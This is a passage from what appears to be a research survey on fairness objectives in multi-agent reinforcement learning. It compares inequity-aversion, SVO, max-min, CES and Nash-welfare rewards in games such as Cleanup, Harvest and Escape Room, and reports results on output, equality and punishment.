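McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with SVO rewards and drew five for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target angle, and in others the targets varied around an average. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when agents eat all its apples. The table shows average group returns, with equality scores in brackets, from 0 (one agent received everything) to 1 (all agents received the same amount).

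| Target angle | Cleanup | HarvestPatch |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | −9.9 (0.16) | 587.6 (0.90) |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 1.1 (0.54) | 665.9 (0.97) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 563.8 (0.41) | 1,552.7 (0.29) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 (0.87) | 1,167.9 (0.76) |

Populations aiming for equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup and only a little more than selfish ones in HarvestPatch. The SVO angle does not depend on how much the group earns, so the target gives agents little reason to clean.

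Fining is a less likely explanation. With positive payoffs, an agent can miss a 45° target by at most 45°. At the penalty strength used in Cleanup, w = 0.1, a miss that large lowers its reward by 0.08 per step. Issuing a fine lowers its reward by 1, so the fine would have to remove the whole penalty for at least 13 steps to make up for that loss. However, McKee and colleagues chose w by testing only altruistic populations, and equal-share agents might have done better with another value.

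The altruistic populations produced much more, but a few agents received most of the output. Because each agent was rewarded for the others' payoffs, most agents did the work and a few specialised in eating.

In Cleanup, the average return of mixed populations rose with their average target, from 6.3 at 45° to 318.5 at 60° and 1,938.5 at 75°. This is consistent with the effective weights, since a higher target angle makes a negative weight on others less likely. Returns varied widely between populations, with a standard deviation of 561 at 75°. In HarvestPatch, the purely altruistic populations still had the highest total.

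### Agents that estimate one another's rewards

Researchers still use inequity-averse agents as a baseline, as Wei and colleagues did for their CES-trained agents. The most detailed recent results come from the October 2026 study by Mohamed and colleagues. Hughes's method requires agents to see one another's rewards, and Mohamed and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could cooperate without this information. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied this model to the other agents' behaviour, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place.

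The agents played three games:

- **Cleanup**, with five agents in the main experiment.
- **Commons Harvest**, a version of Harvest with seven agents and the same fining beam.
- **Escape Room**, in which each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least half the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10. With five agents, the best possible total is 17, from three agents at the lever and two at the door.

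Mohamed and colleagues compared selfish agents with agents that had other-regarding rewards. Inequity-averse agents used the usual formula with running totals. "Benevolent" agents had a linear reward that added a fixed multiple of the others' average running total. A third type was called SVO but put fixed weights on its own and others' totals, so it does not test a target share like the one McKee's agents had.

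Some agents saw the others' true rewards, and some estimated them. The estimates could be used in the agent's reward or only to weight its policy updates. One version also had a look-ahead, which added an estimate of each agent's future rewards to its running total.

For each type of agent, the researchers tried many settings on three random seeds and favoured settings with a high average and little variation. They then used the chosen settings to train new agents on eight other seeds, for 5 million steps in Cleanup and Harvest and 500,000 in Escape Room. The table shows averages over those eight runs, with settings chosen for the highest total return.

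| Agents | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in policy updates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |

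### Refusing apples in Cleanup

With a strong guilt penalty, inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards stopped eating entirely in Cleanup on all three tuning seeds. Tuning therefore led to a weak penalty, with a β of 0.03 and an α of 0 in the experiments with three and seven agents. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Mohamed and colleagues used, this β is below the refusal threshold for any decay setting λ up to about 0.99, so an agent that is ahead still gains from eating.

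A much higher guilt coefficient caused no such problem in Escape Room, where inequity-averse agents with a β of 1 reached the maximum of 17. Escaping ends the episode, so an agent at the door receives the guilt penalty once, rather than at every step while a running total fades.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that running totals mislead agents in Cleanup because they count only past payoffs. An agent that has just cleaned the river appears to be behind, although apples will soon grow for it, and an agent that has just eaten appears to be far ahead. The look-ahead corrects much of this error and doubled the return of inequity-averse agents that used estimates. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The researchers did not directly test whether the same error held back the agents that saw true rewards.

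The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most, but their poorest member earned nothing in any run. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. A linear reward does not penalise this inequality, because an apple adds the same amount to a cleaner's reward whichever of the others eats it.

The evidence that the benevolent agents produced more is weaker than the evidence that they were more unequal. The 95 per cent interval for their total is 1,530 ± 289, which overlaps with 1,353 ± 93 for the inequity-averse agents with look-ahead. The poorest agent earned 0 in the benevolent group and 252 ± 23 in the inequity-averse group. However, a linear reward does not always leave someone with nothing. When benevolent agents used estimates only to weight policy updates, the poorest earned 83, although the two poorest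 still did most of the cleaning.

### Fines and lost harvests in Commons Harvest

Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended Commons Harvest with a group return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only the beam can push a group's return below zero, so these agents must have fired at one another. Each hit lowers the return by 51, so a return of −1,935 implies about 38 hits per episode, or more if the agents ate any apples.

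But the average is a poor guide to a typical run, because its 95 per cent interval extends from about −6,500 to +2,600. One run at about −15,500 and seven runs near zero would give almost exactly this average and interval. If that is what happened, one group lost the equivalent of 300 hits per episode, while the other seven mostly failed to harvest. This would fit Mohamed and colleagues' report that the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

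Envy alone does not explain why agents would stop harvesting, since an agent that is behind gains from every apple it eats. Their guilt penalty may have been strong enough to make them refuse apples, or they may have learned that whoever pulled ahead would be the next target. The returns are consistent with either explanation.

A negative return doesn't prove spite either. Benevolent agents put a positive weight on everyone's payoff, so their reward gives them no incentive to harm others for its own sake. Yet a benevolent version that used estimates in its reward averaged −1,604 in the same game, with an equally wide interval. In a group of nine, the benevolent agents with true rewards fell to −2,268. The inequity-averse agents with true rewards did much worse, at −12,818, and their envy penalty may have added to whatever made the benevolent agents fire.

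In the seven-agent game, the poorest member earned 31 under Mohamed and colleagues' control, more than with any other learner, including those with other-regarding rewards. The control rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored everyone else's, and the group earned 302 in total. The benevolent agents with true rewards earned 657 in total, but about 560 of that went to one agent.

### Larger groups and a partial view

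Inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards did poorly in large groups. In Cleanup they earned 820 with three agents, 964 with five and only 345 with seven, close to the 313 that seven selfish agents earned. In Escape Room their total fell to 3.8 out of a possible 45 with ten agents. With estimates and the look-ahead, Cleanup returns were 664 with three agents, 1,353 with five and 1,006 with seven.

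This is unexpected from the spite threshold alone, since the incentive to harm any one agent weakens as the group grows. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but say they did not isolate the cause. That explanation cannot account for the decline in Cleanup, because the chosen settings for three and seven agents had an envy coefficient of 0, so falling behind did not reduce these agents' rewards.

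In the main experiments, agents could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window and trained for 7 million steps, the inequity-averse agents with look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup. With a memory of earlier observations, they earned about 400.

The look-ahead was the problem, not the estimates of the others' rewards, which still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values. Without the look-ahead, the agents earned 111. Adding it to inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards reduced the return from 573 to zero. An agent had to judge another's prospects from its own view, which showed a different part of the map, and it often got them wrong.

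Such mistakes matter more when an agent's weights on others depend on the state. If an inequity-averse agent wrongly believes that another is ahead, its weight on that agent has the wrong sign. A linear reward keeps the same weight however badly the agent misjudges the other's position. Benevolent agents that used estimates to weight policy updates still produced about 1,280 apples with the partial view, as many as before.

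### A ledger across episodes

In Escape Room, someone has to pull a lever and lose 1 so that others can gain 10. Without an additional rule, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Running reward totals reset each episode, so they don't include an agent's losses from earlier episodes.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger, a moving average of everyone's returns over roughly the last 100 episodes. Agents used their own true returns and estimates of the others'. If an agent had been ahead, the ledger reduced the reward it received for further gains, multiplying them by

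1 − κ · ahead

where "ahead" is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's past lead, and κ sets the strength of the rule.

With the ledger and κ at 1, the worst-off of five inequity-averse agents had an average return of +1.27 per episode, up from −1 without the ledger. All agents escaped regularly in all eight runs with the ledger and in none of the runs without it. The group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. Across group sizes and agent types, groups with a ledger achieved 69 to 80 per cent of the maximum.

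Most of the loss came from poor coordination. In groups of five, each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 per cent of the time. If agents chose independently at that rate, exactly three would pull in only 18 per cent of episodes, which matched the observed rate. Giving agents more accurate information about past returns did not help, because they still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

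The ledger could also do harm. If the researchers applied it from the start, it penalised the first agent to succeed and cooperation never developed, so they had to leave it off until some agent was earning a reasonable return. A high κ can also make gains lower an agent's reward. At κ = 4, which worked for the benevolent agents in Escape Room, any gain does so once the agent's "ahead" score exceeds one quarter.

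In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 versions of the ledger with benevolent agents, and none clearly improved the results. The four strongest versions reduced the total from 1,551 to between 481 and 830 without helping the poorest agent. Cleaning is continuous work, unlike pulling a lever, which agents can take turns doing.

### How learned punishment develops

Selfish agents in McKee's experiments fined one another heavily at first, then gradually learned by trial and error to stop. Firing the beam that imposes a fine reduces an agent's own reward by 1 and rarely benefits it, so agents keep punishing only if something else rewards them for it.

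Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, varied the reward for punishing defectors. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and could punish their partners after each round. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but an agent that punished a defector also received a bonus. With a bonus of 7, the punisher still lost 3 overall, so the agents never learned to punish and did not settle on cooperation. When the bonus was 12, they learned to punish defectors and to cooperate.

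Punishment rose and fell over the 2,000 episodes of training. For roughly the first 140, agents often punished cooperators. They then quickly learned that punishment benefited them only when they punished defectors, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. By episode 475, few defectors were left and punishment had dropped to a low level. But in groups where agents could not choose their partners, free-riding and punishment continued to go through small cycles after episode 750. Free-riding increased when punishment became rare and fell when punishment returned.

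This setting is more favourable than a group of envious agents. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave the bonus only for punishing defectors, so opportunities to profit from punishment disappeared as agents began to cooperate. With an envy penalty, an agent gains by punishing whoever is ahead, including a cooperator that happens to have found more apples.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed agents that punish less when punishment fails. Each agent trains a network to recognise which actions by others hurt it most, and punishes those actions. If the punished agent defects as often as before, the punisher becomes less likely to punish it again. The agents punished persistent defectors often at first, then largely stopped. Opponents that learned became more cooperative and so received less punishment.

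Part of that decline comes from the rule rather than from learning. To see how much the rule mattered, Tang and colleagues also tested agents that punished every defection they recognised. When these agents played one another, they earned almost as much as the adaptive ones (24.62 compared with 24.63 in Coins, for example), because they all learned to avoid punishment by cooperating. But against an opponent that always defected, they kept punishing at a high rate. Adaptive punishment is therefore most useful against opponents that do not respond to punishment.

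In these games, an agent that punishes another loses as much as its target does. The spite threshold predicts that an envious agent would not punish under this rule, because the gap between the two stays the same. A designer who can set how much the punisher loses can therefore remove the incentive for spite while leaving punishment available as a deterrent.

Other learners in the same experiments did worse. Most ordinary learners with a punishment action failed to use it effectively and kept defecting. Tang and colleagues also tested the design in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), which gives agents extra reward for punishing in line with the rest of their group. In Coins, both agents ended up punishing every action, which earned them reward that did not depend on the game, and they never learned to collect coins. An envy penalty is more limited,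 because it rewards harming another agent only while that agent is ahead.

Even when punishment targets only defectors, it can reduce cooperation. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, simulated 10,000 learners on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. A fixed rule made cooperators punish 20 per cent of the time, so they did not learn when to punish. Without punishment, about 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When each punishment took 0.4 from the cooperator's payoff and 0.62 from the defector's, cooperation fell almost to zero, because agents learned to defect to avoid losing payoff by punishing. When the defector lost 0.63 instead, most agents ended up cooperating. Near this threshold, the outcome could also depend on how many agents had cooperated earlier.

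Some groups with other-regarding rewards still fined heavily even after long training. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with memory and a partial view for 14 million steps in Harvest, and one inequity-averse setting with look-ahead collapsed into beam fights. The mutual fining cycle calculated earlier could have caused these fights, but so could agents firing indiscriminately.

The order of events would help to distinguish retaliation from inequity aversion. An agent that retaliates should aim at whoever hit it, whereas an inequity-averse agent should aim at an agent that is ahead of it, even one that has never fired. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that, for language-model agents in a public-goods game, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12.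 These values show little sign of retaliation.

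## Groups trained on max-min and softer fairness objectives

Inequity-averse groups lost output because agents fined one another or refused apples. A max-min objective does not directly reward either behaviour, but it depends only on the lowest payoff, so groups have often had too little to learn from in training. Functions between the minimum and the sum have worked better, although mostly in small experiments.

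### Updating on the worst-off agent alone

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a max-min version of policy gradient, a method that adjusts a policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. A central controller makes the decisions that affect all the agents. Each round of training goes as follows:

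1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record every agent's payoffs.
2. Add up each agent's payoffs in each episode.
3. Average these totals over the batch to estimate each agent's return.
4. Pick the agent with the lowest estimate.
5. Update the policy using that agent's totals alone.

The update in the last step moves the parameters in the direction

g = average over episodes of [R_low · Σ ∇ log π(action | state)]

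where R_low is the chosen agent's total in an episode, π is the policy, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Actions therefore become more likely in proportion to what the poorest agent received.

If A, B and C again average 4, 10 and 2, only C's payoffs affect the update. If C receives nothing in any episode of the batch, R_low is always zero and the policy does not change. With batches of 20 episodes, the size Ju and colleagues used, this would happen in 36 per cent of updates if C found an apple in 5 per cent of episodes, and in 82 per cent if C found one in 1 per cent. When two agents have similar returns, the algorithm updates on whichever had worse luck in the batch.

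For proportional fairness (maximising Nash welfare), Ju and colleagues use every agent's totals and divide each agent's contribution by its estimated return. A, B and C then get weights of 1/4, 1/10 and 1/2. The division fails if an estimate is zero, so they assume all payoffs exceed a small positive minimum.

The policy-gradient method was tested only on randomly generated problems with two agents, two states, two actions and three steps, where it came close to the best possible result. Every payoff in these problems was at least 0.1, so the poorest agent's payoff always provided a training signal.

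### Learning from the minimum in three small games

The signal did disappear in earlier experiments by Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained groups in three games, with five runs for each method:

- **Job scheduling.** Four agents share one resource that only one of them can occupy at a time.
- **The Matthew effect.** Ten agents hunt for targets. Each catch makes an agent larger and faster, so early winners pull ahead.
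- **Manufacturing plant.** Five agents collect gems, and each makes a different part. A finished product needs one part from every agent.

| Reward | Jobs: resource in use | Jobs: poorest agent's share of time | Matthew effect: total catch | Matthew effect: poorest agent | Plant: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 96% | 0% | 791 | 1 | 19 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 4% | 702 | 2 | 19 |
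| Group average | 84% | 5% | 527 | 2 | 9 |
| Group minimum | 47% | 7% | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Minimum plus 0.01 × average | 63% | 9% | 441 | 1 | 23 |
| FEN | 90% | 18% | 830 | 79 | 48 |

In the Matthew effect game, groups trained to maximize the minimum reward caught 18 targets, while agents that moved at random caught 84. The minimum stayed close to zero, so the agents had almost no signal to learn from. Adding one hundredth of the average reward to the objective raised the total to 441. The poorest agent still caught only about one target, so the addition restored the signal without making the group much fairer.

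In job scheduling, training on the minimum helped the worst-off agent, which got 7 per cent of the time instead of nothing, but the resource stood idle for more than half the time. Fairness did not require this idleness, since under FEN the worst-off agent got 18 per cent, more than the 16 per cent that the best-off agent got under minimum training. When Jiang and Lu used one central policy to control all four agents, training on the minimum did even worse. The resource was in use only 12 per cent of the time, and the worst-off agent got nothing.

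The manufacturing plant suits a max-min objective best, because the agent that makes the fewest parts determines how many products the group can finish. Groups trained on the minimum made twice as many products as groups trained on the average, but hardly more than selfish agents did.

FEN, which Jiang and Lu introduced in this study, gives each agent a reward of

(ū/c) / (0.1 + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average payoff so far, ū is the group's average, and c is the largest payoff an agent can get in one step. An agent that is far ahead can raise this reward by earning less. With payoffs of 4, 10 and 2 and c set to 1, B's reward doubles from 5.5 to 11.1 if B throws away 6 units.

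Jiang and Lu's agents did learn to hold back. Each had a controller that switched between a policy for earning and several others trained to behave differently from one another. When an agent was ahead, its controller mostly chose the other policies, which kept it away from the targets in the Matthew effect game. This left more targets for slower agents, which then grew and caught more, so the group caught slightly more in total than selfish agents did. Without the controller, agents trained on the same reward caught only 251 targets and used the shared resource 57 per cent of the time.

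*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, replaced FEN's reward with functions that penalise waste. One was a Gini-weighted sum in which each weight is half the one before, and another was equivalent to a CES function with ρ = 0.1. Each agent learned a selfish policy and a second policy, which was trained on the group objective and took the selfish policy's output as an input. Agents gradually switched from the selfish policy to the second over the first half of training.

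In the Matthew effect game, this design did better on every measure than training a single policy on the same objective. With the Gini-weighted sum, it also beat FEN on both the total catch and the poorest agent's catch. Results were clearly worse when the group policy received random suggestions instead of suggestions from a trained selfish policy. Agents apparently need to learn to earn before they can learn to share, and a pure max-min reward gives most of them no direct reason to learn to earn.

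### A CES mix in Cleanup and Harvest

Wei and colleagues, in a paper they wrote in 2022 and posted in July 2026, trained pairs of agents on a CES function of both agents' returns. They measured each return as the discounted payoffs the agent would receive from the current step onwards, instead of a running total of past payoffs. Like the look-ahead Mohamed and colleagues used, this counts apples an agent will eat later.

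They made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time, and ran each method ten times. The CES agents weighted their own return at 0.3 and the other agent's at 0.7, with ρ at 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. As before, an equality score of 1 means equal payoffs.

| Reward | Hard Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Hard Cleanup: group payoff per step | Hard Cleanup: equality | Harvest: group payoff per step | Harvest: equality |
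|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES mix | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Group average | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own payoff | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Agents trained on the group average cleaned almost as much in total as the CES agents, but one agent did all the cleaning and the pair earned 42 per cent less. Inequity-averse pairs became more equal mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the cleaner, not because the pair cleaned more. The CES mix had a smaller advantage in ordinary Cleanup, where both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the CES mix and in three with inequity aversion.

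In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned less than the selfish pair (0.43 against 0.49), and both pairs had taken almost all the apples by the end of the episode. The CES pair kept harvesting at a steady rate. Wei and colleagues used only one random seed in this game, so the small gap between the first two pairs is weak evidence that inequity aversion is worse than selfishness. The CES pair had a much larger lead, but it also comes from a single run.

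Next, they varied ρ while keeping the weight on an agent's own return at 0.3. In Cleanup, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 did not noticeably change how much the pair cleaned, but it made the cleaning and the payoffs more equal. In Harvest, with five agents, results were similar for ρ from 1 to −1 and improved at −10. Even at −10, the group's return fell from its peak later in training.

The improvement at −10 is notable because the function is close to max-min at that setting. If basic weights are equal, an agent with half another's return gets 2,048 times the other's effective weight. Learning did not stall, probably because every agent in Harvest can eat from the first step, so the lowest return is rarely zero. The same setting might fail in a game like the Matthew effect, where one agent in ten often catches nothing.

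Wei and colleagues also varied the weight on an agent's own return in Cleanup, with ρ fixed at 0.6. As this weight fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the pair cleaned more and shared the work more equally. When the weight became extremely small, both work and payoffs became much less equal.

The effective weights may explain this. An agent with an own weight of 0.3 prefers an apple to go to its partner unless the partner has more than about 8 times as much as the agent. With an own weight of 0.1, the threshold is 243 times as much. Almost selfless agents therefore have little reason to correct even a very unequal split, much like the altruistic populations in McKee's experiments, in which most agents worked so that a few could eat.

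The CES agents fined each other at first, as all the agents did, then stopped. Wei and colleagues list the agents' tendency not to punish free-riders as a limitation, because punishment is important for maintaining cooperation among people and without it the agents' policies are much less varied.

### Proportional fairness and the altruism threshold

A reward based on logarithms gives more weight to an agent the less it has. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, use

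Uᵢ = log xᵢ + w · Σ log xⱼ

where w is the agent's level of altruism. If w is 1, all agents maximise Nash welfare.

They calculate how much altruism two players need in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. An agent whose partner cooperates gets a reward of (1 + w) · log R if it cooperates too, and log T + w · log S if it defects. It therefore cooperates when

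w ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

All payoffs must be positive, and the threshold is at most 1 only if T × S is no larger than R². The earlier game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, breaks the first condition. Adding 1 to every payoff fixes this and gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. As the constant grows, the threshold approaches 2/3, the value for an agent with a fixed weight on its partner's payoff. So a designer who adds a constant to make payoffs positive also changes how altruistic the agents must be.

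The logarithm can also protect an agent from exploitation. In the version with 1 added, the agent cooperates with a defector only if w is above 0.63. When w is between 0.29 and 0.63, it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which is impossible with a fixed weight in this game.

For longer games, Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to each agent's expected return from the start of the episode. They trained seven agents with separate networks in Cleanup. With w set to 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when all agents maximised the sum. With the sum as the objective, only two agents learned to harvest, and the others cleaned or did nothing.

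A fairer objective thus tripled the group's output. Of the values tested, a w of 0.7 gave the highest total, while full altruism (w = 1) gave the lowest total and the most unequal payoffs. Xu and colleagues suggest that other agents' payoffs obscure the effect of an agent's own actions, and that dividing by expected returns reduces this interference. Some of the improvement over the sum may therefore come from easier credit assignment rather than fairness itself.

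The experiment was also a mild test, because episodes lasted only 100 steps and, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, apples grew too quickly for seven agents to make them scarce. A second learning algorithm gave noisy results, the best of them at w = 0.5. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also reports more equal payoffs with high totals in Cleanup and Harvest, using a family of objectives that ranges from the sum of payoffs to the minimum payoff. It proves that its method steadily improves the objective, but again only for games with positive payoffs.

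### When equality costs output

In Cleanup, sharing the work can raise the total reward. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, also study a game in which equality must lower the total. A green agent and a red agent each get 1 for any coin they collect, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green. The red agent can earn more only by taking green coins, and each one gives it 1 but leaves the green agent 3 worse off than if the green agent had collected it.

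If the agents collect every coin, the best outcomes per 16 coins under three objectives are:

| Objective | Green agent | Red agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Nash welfare | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Max-min | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Max-min lowers the total by 44 per cent here. The red agent gains, so this is not levelling-down, but max-min always favours this kind of exchange despite the large loss.

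Kim and Sycara's method compares the update that would help an agent itself with the one that would help the group average, rather than training on the minimum. If the updates conflict, the method follows the one whose objective has the lower value, after removing the part that would harm the other objective. In a test with two agents, their returns were nearly equal, and the poorer agent did better than under any other method tested. In Cleanup with four agents, the average return matched that from training on the group's reward, and the poorest agent got more.

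By contrast, the games that Dodwadmath and Maghsudi used could not show a loss in total payoff from fairness. They trained a mediator to maximise the lowest payoff by choosing which selfish agent leads, and reported only that lowest payoff. In all their two-player games, the fair choice also produces the larger total. In their version of Chicken, for example, it gives each agent 6, while the alternatives give one agent 7 and the other 2.

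### Equal poverty and equal plenty

The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation depend only on relative shares, so both are zero whether every agent gets 1 or every agent gets 100. Zimmer and colleagues therefore require a fair objective to reward efficiency too, since otherwise giving everyone nothing would score as well as giving everyone 100.

A group can score well on equality while doing poorly overall. In Jiang and Lu's Matthew effect game, FEN had a coefficient of variation of 0.06 both with and without its controller, but the group caught 830 targets with it and 251 without it. In Wei and colleagues' Harvest experiment, the selfish pair had the highest equality score, 0.99, after almost stripping the map. In Kim and Sycara's version of Harvest, the inequity-averse group had the lowest Gini coefficient of the seven methods, 0.087, but one of the lowest returns.

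Zimmer and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of traffic lights at nine junctions. FEN made waiting times more equal than random switching did, but it had the longest total waiting time of any method. They suggest that FEN's good equality scores may be partly due to its low efficiency.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. If one of seven agents takes everything, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a Gini coefficient of 0.86, while Wei and colleagues' formula gives an equality score of 0, equivalent to a Gini coefficient of 1. Negative payoffs can also push the coefficient beyond its normal range. In the coin game, Kim and Sycara report a coefficient of 0.509 for selfish agents, but the maximum for two agents with non-negative payoffs is 0.5.

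Kim and Sycara avoid these problems in their main results by reporting the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. These measures alone cannot identify levelling-down, which requires comparing each agent's payoff under the fairness objective with its payoff under an alternative, to check whether anyone gained from the better-off agents' losses.

### Which losses appeared in training

The clearest losses under max-min occurred because agents failed to learn, not because they learned to prefer lower payoffs. In the Matthew effect game, the poorest agent in a group trained on max-min caught nothing, and the best-off agent caught 7 targets, compared with 22 under random play. This resembles levelling-down, but the group would have scored higher on its objective if the poorest agent had caught anything.

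Agents trained with FEN, whose reward penalises being ahead, have also learned to refuse gains. In Jiang and Lu's games, other agents could take what they left, so refusing mostly redistributed the gains. The clearest example of trained agents levelling down is still Hughes's two-room game, where envious agents removed their richer neighbour's apples. Those agents were trained with an inequity-aversion reward, not max-min.

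Max-min's failure to penalize waste among the better-off is still known mainly from theory. Jiang and Lu's experiments could not test it because their agents had no action that directly destroyed another's payoff. The closest test is the five-agent Harvest group with ρ at −10. Its agents could fine one another, and a loss to a much richer agent would hardly have affected the objective. That group did better than those with higher values of ρ, which suggests that heavy fining was not a problem, but Wei and colleagues did not report how often its agents fined one another.

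## Groups with unequal, selfish or adaptive members

In most of the experiments above, every agent earned the same amount for the same work and learned from the same kind of reward. A fairness reward can fail when agents differ in what they can earn, and a selfish member can take advantage of the others' concern. Some designs try to prevent this by making an agent's concern depend on how others behave, but the others can then manipulate that concern.

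### When some agents earn more per apple

Demir and colleagues changed Harvest and Coins so that agents get unequal payoffs for the same behaviour. In their ten-agent Harvest, five agents get 0.5 for each apple and five get 1.5. In Coins, one agent gets 0.5 per coin and the other gets 1.5. An agent loses twice its own per-coin reward when the other takes one of its coins. The beam in this Harvest removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it, so the attacker gains a share of the apples the target would have eaten.

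With inequity aversion, the low earners in Harvest stopped moving altogether and the high earners collected the remaining apples. A rough calculation uses the settings from Demir and colleagues (α = 3, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9) and assumes that every agent eats one apple every ten steps. The running totals then settle at about 1.4 for a high earner and 0.5 for a low earner. The envy penalty lowers each low earner's reward by about 1.5 per step, which is 30 times what it earns from apples, so its own payoff counts for little. All ten agents behave identically in this example, so the penalty doesn't indicate whether anyone has defected.

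With SVO rewards and a target of equal shares, the group earned more and fired less than with inequity aversion. The two types of agent fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were aiming at them. The formula favours this because a running total shrinks by about 94 per cent during 25 steps without food, so removing an agent with three times the total lowers the others' average by three times as much. The difference in time out disappeared when they changed the comparison, which supports their explanation over the possibility that the high earners were easier to hit because of where they stood.

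### Comparing each agent with its own range

Their repair has three parts. The main one is the rescaling mentioned earlier, which turns each agent's running total e into a

score = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

so that 0 is the worst the agent has done and 1 is the best. To explain why this matters, Demir and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. A comparison of raw sentences makes the betrayer look like the victim. After rescaling, the betrayer scores 1 and the partner 0.

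A multiplier also strengthens the fairness penalties of agents with more influence on the game. In the inequity-averse version of Harvest, the multiplier is 6 for high earners and 4 for low earners. Finally, instead of seeing everyone's running total, agents exchange scores with the agents in view and pass on the most recent scores they have for the rest.

With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins, while selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged a return of zero. In Harvest, returns rose and low earners no longer removed high earners more often than they removed each other. The repair also helped when agents differed in ability. In a Harvest group where half the agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion increased the difference between the two types, and the repaired version removed it.

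Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only together. Local information cannot explain the improvement in Coins, because each agent sees the whole grid there. The effects of the rescaling and the multipliers are harder to separate, because the multipliers (between 4 and 13.5 for inequity aversion) also made the penalties much stronger relative to their basic coefficients. The researchers chose the multipliers by hand and suggest that agents could learn them instead.

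Rescaling doesn't remove inequality between the types. A low earner that gets 10 and a high earner that gets 30 count as equal if both do equally well by their own standards. Rescaling also makes an agent's score depend on its history, which a strategic agent could exploit.

Suppose a selfish agent's running total has ranged from 0 to 4 and is now 2, so its score is 0.5. If it strips a patch of apples and briefly reaches 8, a total of 2 will afterwards give a score of only 0.25. It could then double its total to 4 without scoring above 0.5. As long as 8 remains the recorded maximum, envious agents would have less reason to attack it and guilty agents more reason to help it. Stripping the patch also brings apples immediately, so a learner could discover this tactic without understanding the formula.

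An agent can manipulate a victim's range too. If an agent's total in Coins has ranged from 0 to 2, a total of 1 gives it a score of 0.5. If the other player once drives the agent's total down to −3 by taking the agent's coins, a later total of 1 gives a score of 0.8, so the victim looks better off because it was harmed. Agents could also report false scores, since they learn one another's scores through communication. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, every agent computed and reported its score as the algorithm required, so the experiments don't show how often learners would find these tricks.

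### Moral rewards and a selfish partner

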